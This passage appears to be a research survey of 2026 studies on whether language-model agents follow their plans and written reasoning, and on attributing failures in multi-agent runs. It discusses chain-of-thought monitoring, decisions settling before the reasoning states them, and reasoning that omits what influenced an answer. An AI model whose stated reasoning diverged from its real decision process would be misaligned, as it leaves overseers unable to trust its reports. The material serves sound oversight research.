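An agent that follows its plan may be following its training. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, separated the two by changing the plan. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair faults in real software projects. The standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers tested four models with this plan and seven variations:

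- no plan at all
- the plan without the reproduction phase
- the plan without the validation phase
- the plan with existing tests added at the beginning and end
- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
- the plan with patching moved before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps as a reminder

To measure how well a run complied with its plan, they combined three scores between 0 and 1:

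PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occurred. POC is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases. PPF is lower if the agent added unplanned phases. Suppose an agent reproduces the fault before it navigates, then patches and validates. It completes all four phases, three of them in the right order, and adds none, so its compliance is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91. An agent that only navigates and patches gets (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63. Compliance does not reflect how well a phase is done, so a useless test counts as much as a good one.

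Without a plan, the models used workflows from their training. Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases, and GPT-5 mini followed a similar course but often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly navigated and patched. Because Devstral-small follows most of the standard phases even without a plan, the match between its plan and its behaviour is poor evidence that the plan caused the behaviour.

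All four models still solved fewer issues without the standard plan. The drop was largest for the DeepSeek models, although they had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small. A plan can apparently help an agent that does not follow it step by step.

Omissions from a plan can matter too. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced faults in many runs, but less consistently than with no plan. They also solved notably fewer issues, whereas removing the entire plan had reduced that number only slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is less clear, because when its plan left out reproduction, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and many of those runs ended early as a result.

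When the order of the steps changed, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the new plan required, but Devstral-small still reproduced the fault first. Reminders raised success for all four models but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3.

Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy problems and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was more likely to fail anyway.

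### Swapping an agent's reasoning

Changing a developer's plan shows whether instructions affect what an agent does. Testing whether an agent acts on its own reasoning requires changing that reasoning and keeping everything else the same. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. It occasionally received a message that a background job had switched a file's lock, but the message didn't include whether the file was now locked. The agent could work this out from the full history, which always stayed in its context. When it reasoned before each command, 1 to 5 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. Without reasoning, the figure was 23 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

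The researchers then created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. They had the model write its reasoning for each version, then swapped the reasoning between the two. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file.

| History | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | Written for this history | 0 | 0 |
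| File locked | Written for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | Written for this history | 45 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agent moved a locked file almost as often as it would have moved an unlocked one, even though its context showed that the file was locked. The same happened with Qwen3-8B when a background job had switched the lock after the start. It moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning. In these histories, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file even when it was unlocked and the reasoning was its own, so swapping the reasoning could have little effect.

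The content of the reasoning mattered, but the facts alone were not enough. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length gave no benefit. An accurate table of every lock helped, but in this experiment the agent still broke the rule in 32 per cent of attempts with Qwen3-8B and 16 per cent with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 6 and 4 per cent with its own reasoning. When the researchers edited only the statements about locks, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent seems to act more on the conclusion it writes about what to do than on the facts it writes along the way.

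Mouseli and Moayedi also found that deleting reasoning from earlier steps made little difference in runs of eight turns, as long as the agent reasoned again before each command. In runs of sixteen turns, keeping that reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

A note that was accurate when written can also cause a wrong action once the situation changes. The researchers took 75 histories in which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and added a message that the file's lock had been switched. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with the notes in its context and in 10 cases without them. When it reasoned again with the notes in its context, it moved the file in 21 cases.

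### When the decision forms

The timing test requires measuring a model's decision while it is still reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model wrote its reasoning and then moved up, down, left or right. The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points, forced an immediate choice, and recorded the probability of each move.

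Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, somewhat above the 0.25 expected by chance. By the final quarter, the average had reached 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Okcu and colleagues define the commitment point as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. The median commitment point was 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning, so typically about half of the text came after the choice had stabilised.

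Someone reading the reasoning as it appeared would also have learned of the choice well after the researchers could measure it. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the model explicitly committed to a move, and in all but one the forced choice had settled earlier. The median gap was 523 tokens. But the choice was far from settled when the reasoning began, so these results don't show that the model chose first and then produced all of its reasons afterward.

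Editing the model's reasoning could change its move even when it strongly preferred another. The researchers added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice when its original move had a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases. In another experiment, the researchers combined the prompt for one decision with the reasoning from another. The move that matched the reasoning then had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt.

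Editing activations worked much less well. The team edited activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe (a simple classifier that reads information from activations) could predict how settled the model's decision was. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as a push of equal size in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for these tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer tested. These edits covered a short stretch of text, so other edits might work better. The researchers accept that the model may still use the information the probe read.

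They also asked whether the model's moves agreed with its beliefs about the grid. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be, and a second method inferred from its past moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value that the chosen move *a* gives up:

R = maxₐ′ E[ g(T(s, a′)) ] − E[ g(T(s, a)) ]

Here T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, g is the inferred value of a state, and E averages over the states that are possible according to the probes. If the best available move has an expected value of 1.0 and the model picks one worth 0.6, then R is 0.4. Reasoning reduced the average R from 0.47 to 0.27, although the probes located the agent less accurately afterwards. The inferred values are rough, since they predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning.

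The model's answers to direct questions were similarly disconnected from its moves. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved into the wall anyway. In the reasoning that the team examined with these questions, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but one of its answers about the grid became right or wrong at the same point in only 14 of those cases. An accurate record of what a model reports about its situation may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

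### Replay pairing

An agent may write a plan at the start and act on it only much later, if at all. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, introduced replay pairing to measure how much an earlier plan still affects the model's computation at each later step. (Researchers also use replays to look for the causes of failures, but here the aim is only to measure influence.) The method works as follows:

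1. Run an agent normally, and ask it for a plan before its second action. The request and the plan stay in its history, which is condition A.
2. Replay the same thoughts, actions and observations without the request and the plan, which is condition B.
3. Before each action, record the model's activations in both conditions at the last token of the prompt.
4. Discard whatever the model writes in condition B, so that both histories continue with the actions from A.

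The contrast at step *s* and layer *ℓ* of the network is the cosine distance between the two sets of activations:

contrast(s, ℓ) = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B) = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

The contrast is 0 if the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and 1 if they are at right angles. Before the plan appears, the histories are identical, so the contrast is practically 0.

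Mehta and Datta tested Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. In Qwen3-32B, tested on a small exploratory set of 15 tasks, the contrast instead grew to about 0.13 by the last steps measured, so rapid fading is not a general property of language models.

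The fall in Llama is also hard to interpret, because the two histories differ in more than the plan. Condition A is longer, its later messages are in different positions, and it includes an extra exchange between user and model. Parts of the plan also enter condition B through the agent's later thoughts. If the agent's first thought after planning is "I will follow my plan and check the fridge", the replay copies this sentence into B. The contrast may then fall because both histories contain part of the plan, even if the plan matters as much as before.

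Reasoning models make this problem worse because they restate their plans at length. Removing the reasoning only from B does not solve it, because the histories then differ before the plan appears. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would need further comparisons, such as replacing the plan with irrelevant text of the same length.

It is unclear whether the contrast is connected to behaviour. In the 31 runs where another language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of about 4.5 steps before the first departure. This fall may not be an early warning, because the contrast usually falls within a few steps and so would fall before most departures anyway.

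In a separate test, the researchers removed old messages from the agent's context, as many systems do when a history gets too long. They ran each of the four policies 150 times with Llama-3.1-70B.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 56.7% |
| Keep only the instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| Keep these and the plan | 20.7% |
| Keep these and add reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

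Keeping the plan did not recover the lost performance, which suggests the agent needed the observations and results the system had deleted. The comparison is rough because the policies left different amounts of text in the context. The researchers also no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate margins of error.

In another experiment on 30 ALFWorld household tasks, repeatedly inserting the plan did not help, although such reminders helped SWE-agent. The household tasks need only a few planned actions, while a software repair can fill the context with files and error messages, so reminders may be more useful in software repair.

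### A cause that is not a full explanation

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, and Mouseli and Moayedi found that actions closely follow reasoning. These findings are compatible because the experiments with hints test what leads a model to write a piece of text, while the swaps test how that text affects what the model does next.

When Qwen3-8B moved a locked file after its reasoning was swapped, the supplied text caused the move, and anyone who read the text could have predicted it. But the text was a false account of the history, because the model had written it for a different history. Similarly, a model that follows a user's hint may write "X is cheapest, so choose X" and then act on that sentence. Reading the sentence would help someone monitor what the model is about to do, but would not show them that the hint was the reason.

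Lanham and colleagues could often damage a chain of thought without changing the answer, which is harder to explain. Perhaps models can answer many questions without writing anything, so their answers depend little on the text. In the file task, an agent that did not reason made far more mistakes, so writing probably let the model do work it could not easily do otherwise. Mouseli and Moayedi cite proposals that written reasoning is most useful for monitoring when the model has to do much of its computation in writing.

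The kind of edit also matters. Changing a fact in the middle of the reasoning hardly ever changed whether the agent moved a file, but a sentence that named a different move in the grid usually changed the model's choice. So if editing a minor fact has no effect, that doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning.

### What a sub-agent can act on

In all of these swaps, the agent had the reasoning in its own context. A sub-agent usually sees only its instruction and some selected context, so the orchestrator's reasoning can affect it only through what the orchestrator sends it and the tools and model the orchestrator chooses for it.

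An investigator would therefore need to test separately whether the orchestrator's reasoning drives its instructions and whether those instructions drive the sub-agents. For the first test, the investigator could change the reasoning and see whether the orchestrator writes different sub-tasks. For the second, they could change only an instruction and see whether the sub-agent acts differently. In the battery run, the orchestrator might have reasoned that cycle life matters because the user asked about ten years of use, and then sent B only "find the cycle lives". If someone deleted the reference to ten years from that reasoning and the orchestrator still sent the same instruction, B would behave as before, apart from random variation.

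The SWE-agent experiments are a better guide to how instructions affect a sub-agent than the ReAct loop of Oota and colleagues, because the model in SWE-agent received a plan it had not written. In the ReAct loop, a single agent carried out a finished plan that the same model had written. The SWE-agent results suggest that a sub-agent will fill gaps in an instruction with habits from its training, and may override an instruction that conflicts with those habits. Neither study measured how faithfully a sub-agent carries out one part of a larger plan when it cannot see the rest.

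A sub-agent may also depend on the text more than the agents in these experiments did. In the file task, the full history was always available, so an agent that reasoned again could discover that a note was out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi note that earlier reasoning may matter more in systems that delete or summarise old observations. If the orchestrator tells C that Y lasts 200 cycles, C has no datasheet to check, so reasoning again could at most make it doubt the figure.

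## Can the record of a run show which step caused its failure?

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. That step is called the decisive step. In the battery run, it might be step 4, where the datasheet reader opened the wrong sheet.

Reading long traces takes people a lot of time, so researchers have tried using a language model, known as a judge, to find the cause of a failure. They compare its answers with labels from human experts. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the judge identifies the labelled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. If the judge correctly identified the datasheet reader but picked the wrong one of its actions, its answer would count towards agent accuracy but not step accuracy.

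### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the task along with a dataset called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other system is Magentic-One, whose 58 logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

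The researchers tried three ways of presenting a log to a judge, using GPT-4o for the main results:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

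The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over tests in which the judge had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it did not.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
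| Binary search | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

The paper's best overall results are 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, achieved by different methods (all at once and step by step, respectively). Random guessing would find the step about 12 per cent of the time by the same average.

The battery run suggests why the methods have different strengths. A judge that reads step by step might find no error at step 4, because a request for a datasheet looks normal. It might then stop at step 6, where the cost of $2.50 is obviously implausible, and attribute the failure to C. A judge that reads the whole log can connect the two steps, but it has to find one line in a long text.

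A rough location can still save a developer some reading. On the long logs, the all-at-once judge picked a step within five steps of the labelled one in 43 per cent of cases. All three methods correctly identified WebSurfer as the agent most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

### Newer judges

Judges have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for recent models on part of Who&When.

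| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. Opus 4.8 labelled the failure step correctly in 11 of the long logs, and Opus 5 did so in 10. With 10 correct out of 28, the true rate could plausibly be from about 21 to 54 per cent, so the table cannot rank these models reliably. The researchers also ran the models through Cursor's software for building coding agents, which may have affected the results.

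The improvement over GPT-4o is too large to dismiss, even though the test sets differ. With the same style of prompt, the best small model found the step in 10.7 per cent of the long logs, less than half the rate of the weakest closed model. Zheng and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their claim that closed models only modestly outperform much smaller open ones on these logs. The best judges still miss the labelled step in most long logs.

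### Reading the judge's activations

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a judge's activations contain a better answer than the one it writes. They studied seven open models with roughly 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes on each:

1. The model reads a log, and the researchers record its activations at the last token of every step, at two points in each layer.
2. They label the activations from the failing step 1 and those from all other steps 0.
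3. For each of these points in the network, they train a classifier that gives every step a score, s = w · x + b. Here x is the rescaled list of activations, and the training sets the weights w and the constant b.
4. On a new log, the step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

For every model, the probe found the labelled step more often than the best of three prompting methods did. On short logs, the probes found it in 37 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the best prompting methods in 11 to 24 per cent. On long logs, the probes found it in 18 to 29 per cent of cases and the best prompting methods in 4 to 18 per cent.

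The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but that name may be too strong. The probes learned from labelled logs, while the prompted models received no such training. A probe could therefore learn that failures tend to come early, or that a certain agent is often at fault, even if the model hasn't worked out what went wrong. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only each step's position and the name of its agent. They also don't explain how they chose which point in the network to use for each reported score. Picking the best of dozens of points on 28 test logs would inflate the result.

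A probe does not change the model's answer, so the team developed a method called grafting to change the answer. Grafting works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on.

1. On the training logs, find up to five "locator" heads. When the model is about to answer, these heads most often direct the largest share of their attention to the labelled step.
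2. Find up to five "writer" heads, which contribute most directly to the step number the model gives, whether or not that number is correct.
3. On a new log, let the locator heads vote for a step.
4. Adjust the writer heads' values so that the model becomes more likely to output the number of the winning step.

For each writer head *i*, the adjustment in step 4 is

zᵢ ← zᵢ + β (‖z‖ / ‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ

where zᵢ is the head's value, vᵢ is the direction that most increases the winning number's score, and β sets the strength of the change. The fraction scales the change to the size of z, the combined values of all the heads in that layer.

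Grafting needs no label for the new log, but it needs labelled logs to find the locator heads. It raised step accuracy above the best prompt for every model on both sets of logs. With the smallest Qwen model, for example, step accuracy on short logs rose from 23.8 to 38.1 per cent. But agent accuracy was lower than with the best prompt in 3 of the 14 comparisons. The gains show that the locator heads' vote contains useful information, but grafting also pushes the model towards that vote. A program could have read and reported the vote without changing the model.

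Both methods analyze the judge's activations rather than those of the agents that acted. If a judge's activations mark step 4 of the battery run as the failure, they reflect how the judge processed the text of that step. They provide no evidence about what happened inside the datasheet reader when it chose the wrong sheet. Because the judge can be a different model from the agents, an investigator can use an open model to judge logs from agents whose activations nobody outside the company can access.

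### What the agents had in front of them

Who&When records what agents wrote, but not the full input each one received. In the battery run, such a log would contain C's figure of $2.50 but might not show whether C received the number 200 or made it up. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures, developers can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

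Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, appeared in April 2026 and contains 220 failed traces: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent whose modules count as separate components. A program between each system and its language model recorded every request and response. The traces also include the agents' settings and a description of the system's design.

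The team removed parts of this record to measure how much each contributed. The judge, GPT-4o, had access to the correct answer or the test results. It either read the whole trace at once or used tools to look up specific steps.

| Record available to the judge | Agent, whole trace | Step, whole trace | Agent, with tools | Step, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
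| No settings or design | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Inputs therefore help a judge considerably, especially with finding the step. The improvement of "up to 76%" in the abstract is the rise from 17 to 30 per cent, which still leaves most decisive steps unidentified. Magentic-One's decisive errors cluster near the start of a run, where the judge did worst. It found only 8 per cent of those in the first third of the trace, compared with 52 per cent in the last third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until something later fails.

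GPT-4o is now an old model, and Zheng and colleagues gave the newer judges only Who&When's logs. The newer judges' accuracy with complete inputs could be much higher than either paper's figures.

### Two benchmarks, two culprits

Higher accuracy is useful only if the labels identify the right step, and the benchmarks define the right step differently. Who&When starts with a failed run τ and imagines replacing the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the action is a decisive error when

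Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the corrected run. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts.

The result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would repair all later mistakes too, so correcting even a harmless early mistake could turn the run into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step, so a correction counts only if the agents can complete the task from there.

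The people who labelled Who&When did not re-run the systems to test either version. They followed a guideline to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the result. The guideline allowed for some subjectivity, and researchers who later re-annotated the data found some of the labels uncertain.

TraceElephant attributes a failure to the point at which it became inevitable, taking each component's duties into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses the error it was supposed to catch, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error.

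Applied to the battery run, the definitions lead to different answers.

| Definition | Decisive step | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that changes the result (Who&When's formula) | 4 | Datasheet reader | With the correct sheet, C would calculate $0.14 and the system would choose Y |
| Most serious mistake (Who&When's guideline) | 4 or 9 | Datasheet reader or orchestrator | Annotators could reasonably disagree about which mistake was worse |
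| Missed duty to correct an error (TraceElephant's principle) | 9 | Orchestrator | Its job was to review what went wrong, and it could still have ordered a check of the datasheet |

The answer under TraceElephant's principle also depends on how the developer assigned duties. If B's instructions required it to check each datasheet against the model named in the question, and no other agent had to review the figures, the decisive step would be B's report at step 5. Changing the agents' instructions can therefore change which agent is blamed, even if the events of the run stay the same.

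Both benchmarks are right about the battery run, because each answer suits a different repair. But a judge trained on one benchmark's labels could be marked wrong on the other for a sensible answer.

Other methods add rules. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) selects the earliest step that turned valid input into an abnormal result, a rule that points to the datasheet reader. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each one explains the failure. This could favour step 9, because the decision to compare only purchase prices led directly to the answer X. Some benchmarks do not choose a single decisive error. *DCFA* (2026) notes that TRAIL marks every error in a run and that AgentErrorBench marks mistakes that set off a cascade of others.

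### When is a failure inevitable?

Chen and colleagues also state their definition as a formula:

t* = min { t : Ω(τ≤ₜ ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every τ′ in C(τ≤ₜ) }

Here τ≤ₜ is the run up to step *t*, C(τ≤ₜ) is the set of all possible continuations from there, and ⊕ joins the run so far to a continuation. Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The decisive step t* is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

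This condition is much stricter than the idea of a missed duty, and it works badly for systems whose outputs vary. The researchers ran their systems at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token. After step 9 of the battery run, the orchestrator would probably follow its new plan and answer X. But it might still return to the user's question, which was about cost per kilowatt-hour, and send an agent back to the datasheet. As long as this could happen, however rarely, the failure is not inevitable, so the condition might not hold until the system gives its final answer at step 10.

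The opposite problem would arise if the system and everything it interacts with were deterministic. The only possible continuation from step 1 would be the one that failed, so the formula would select step 1, even though the orchestrator divided the task reasonably there.

A more practical rule would choose the earliest step after which the chance of success falls below a threshold, such as 5 per cent. Someone would have to choose the threshold and estimate the chance by continuing the run from the same point many times. Even if 100 out of 100 continuations failed, the chance of success could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

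TraceElephant's labels come from three people reading traces, not from such an estimate. Their independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People can apparently apply the informal principle fairly consistently. It is unclear how many traces these scores cover, because the paper also describes dividing the traces evenly among the three people.

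The team also tested a judge that could re-run part of a trace. It proposed up to three suspect steps, changed the input at each one to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. Step accuracy rose from 30 to 33 per cent. The researchers did not continue these runs to the end, partly because a system with deeper design problems might fail even after a good correction. The check can therefore show whether the agents' behaviour improved over those few steps, but not whether the task would have succeeded.

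### When experts disagree

A benchmark with one label per run assumes that there is one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16 per cent were marked by all three, 28 per cent by two, and 56 per cent by only one.

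Analysts sometimes disagreed because they had different ideas of how to solve the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. In the battery run, an analyst would mark B's report at step 5 if they expected every figure to come with a source, but not if they thought a short summary was enough.

The researchers ranked each log's steps by how many experts had marked them, and scored judges by how well they reproduced the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on Magentic-One's logs and 0.79 on shorter ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The researchers argue that earlier benchmarks made judges look incapable by accepting only one answer.

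This is probably part of the explanation, but the new task is also more forgiving, since a judge gets credit for any marked step it ranks highly. The model's ability matters too, since recent judges do much better than GPT-4o on Who&When, which still accepts only one answer. The experts' disagreement also doesn't show that every marked step helped cause the failure, because nobody corrected those steps and ran the system again.

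### Types of failure

A developer can sometimes learn enough from the type of failure, without identifying the step that caused it. The most widely cited classification is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its 14 types of failure in three categories: system design problems, such as disobeying the task's requirements; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or incorrect verification. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the 1,642 traces in MAST, which come from seven frameworks.

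The battery run fits several failure types. B withheld the source of its figure, the orchestrator's final plan did not use the measure the user had asked for, and nobody checked the model number on the datasheet. These labels suggest three repairs, but they don't show which would have prevented the failure. Published frequencies for the individual types also need to be treated with caution. *Maat* (2026) leaves them out because the percentages in the latest revision of MAST differ from those in its earlier drafts.

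### AgenTracer

Researchers can also get labels by re-running systems to apply Who&When's definition. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind Who&When, did this in two ways.

For failed runs, DeepSeek-R1 received the trace and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposed a small correction that was not supposed to reveal the full solution, and the system continued from there. If the run still failed, DeepSeek-R1 moved on to the next step. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as decisive. For successful runs, they corrupted an action at a randomly chosen step and labelled that step as decisive if the run then failed.

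This produced more than 2,000 labelled traces from six multi-agent frameworks. The team used them to train AgenTracer-8B, a judge based on the fairly small model Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. If an answer has the required format, its reward is

R = ½ exp( −(t̂ − t*)² / 2 ) + ½ [agent correct]

where t̂ is the step the judge names, t* is the labelled step, and the last term is ½ for the right agent and 0 for the wrong one. A judge that names the right agent and step gets 1. If it names the right agent but misses the step by one, it gets 0.80, and if it misses by two, 0.57. This partial credit gives the model something to learn from near misses.

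On Who&When, the trained judge's main advantage was in identifying the agent responsible for a failure. Without access to the correct answer, it identified the labelled agent in 64 per cent of the long logs, compared with 50 per cent for the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The gains in step accuracy were small.

| Logs | Judge knows the correct answer | AgenTracer-8B, step accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4, step accuracy |
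|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Yes | 20.7% | 17.2% |
| Long | No | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Short | Yes | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| Short | No | 37.3% | 38.8% |

The difference between 20.7 and 19.0 per cent of the 58 long logs is a single log. The results suggest that training can make a small judge perform as well as a much larger one from 2025, which makes diagnosis cheaper but not necessarily much more precise.

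The team also gave the judge's explanations to systems that had failed, as advice for their next attempt. Over three rounds, performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent, depending on the system and the task. Two established methods of self-criticism, both using GPT-4.1, did less well, and one made some results worse. The gains are useful, but they do not show that the judge found the true cause each time, because advice to check a file's date, for example, could help even if the earlier run had failed for another reason.

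The replay labels can also be wrong, because a replay can succeed by luck. The published procedure tries each correction once, starting with the earliest step, and stops at the first success. Suppose the real error is at the sixth step, and 10 per cent of replays succeed even when the correction changes nothing important. The chance that at least one of the five earlier replays succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. In those cases, the procedure would label a harmless step as the cause and stop before reaching the real error.

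## Can replaying a run with one change establish the cause?

A trace records what happened in a failed run. To claim that the wrong datasheet caused the wrong answer about the batteries, an investigator also needs to know what would have happened with the right one. Under the but-for test, which lawyers use, the datasheet caused the failure if the system would have succeeded without it. Researchers call the alternative counterfactual because it never happened.

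To see what would have happened otherwise, people can restore a software run to a chosen step, change one message (an intervention) and let the agents continue. AgenTracer labelled decisive steps this way, but a single replay can succeed by luck.

### DoVer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, first reread 29 failed runs from Who&When, the dataset of failures labelled by experts, and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In five, it was unclear which agent was at fault. In seven, the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

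One run had both of the first two problems. The agents had to find an entry in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. In the first attempt, WebSurfer scrolled through the archive without reaching the entry. In the second, the orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting that the control was missing. A label that names only one agent and one step leaves out part of this failure.

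GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53 per cent of the runs with clear labels and 7 per cent of those with uncertain labels, although the uncertain runs may also have been harder. Poor prompts had also lowered the early judges' accuracy. GPT-4o sometimes gave a step number higher than the number of steps in the log. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6 to 21 per cent on long logs and from 15 to 40 per cent on short ones.

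Ma and colleagues concluded that a proposed cause should be tested, not just compared with a label. DoVer (short for "do-then-verify") does this in four stages:

1. Split the run. A language model finds each point at which the system made or revised a plan. The steps from one plan to the next form a trial.
2. Form a hypothesis. For each trial, the model names a suspect agent and step, and gives a reason.
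3. Write an edit. The model rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions to a sub-agent.
4. Replay. The system returns to the suspect step with its earlier history intact, receives the edit and continues. Each edit gets three replays.

In the battery run, DoVer would split the log into two trials at step 9, where the orchestrator re-planned. For the first, it might test whether the datasheet reader was at fault. DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, and the reader took its instructions from B, so DoVer would have to change the orchestrator's instructions to B. For the second, it might replace the price comparison with a plan to check Y's datasheet. Either edit could lead to the correct answer.

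The table shows results for Magentic-One using GPT-4o. The published Who&When logs did not contain enough information to restart the system, so the researchers reran the tasks and collected new failures.

| Tasks | Edits | Successful replays | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
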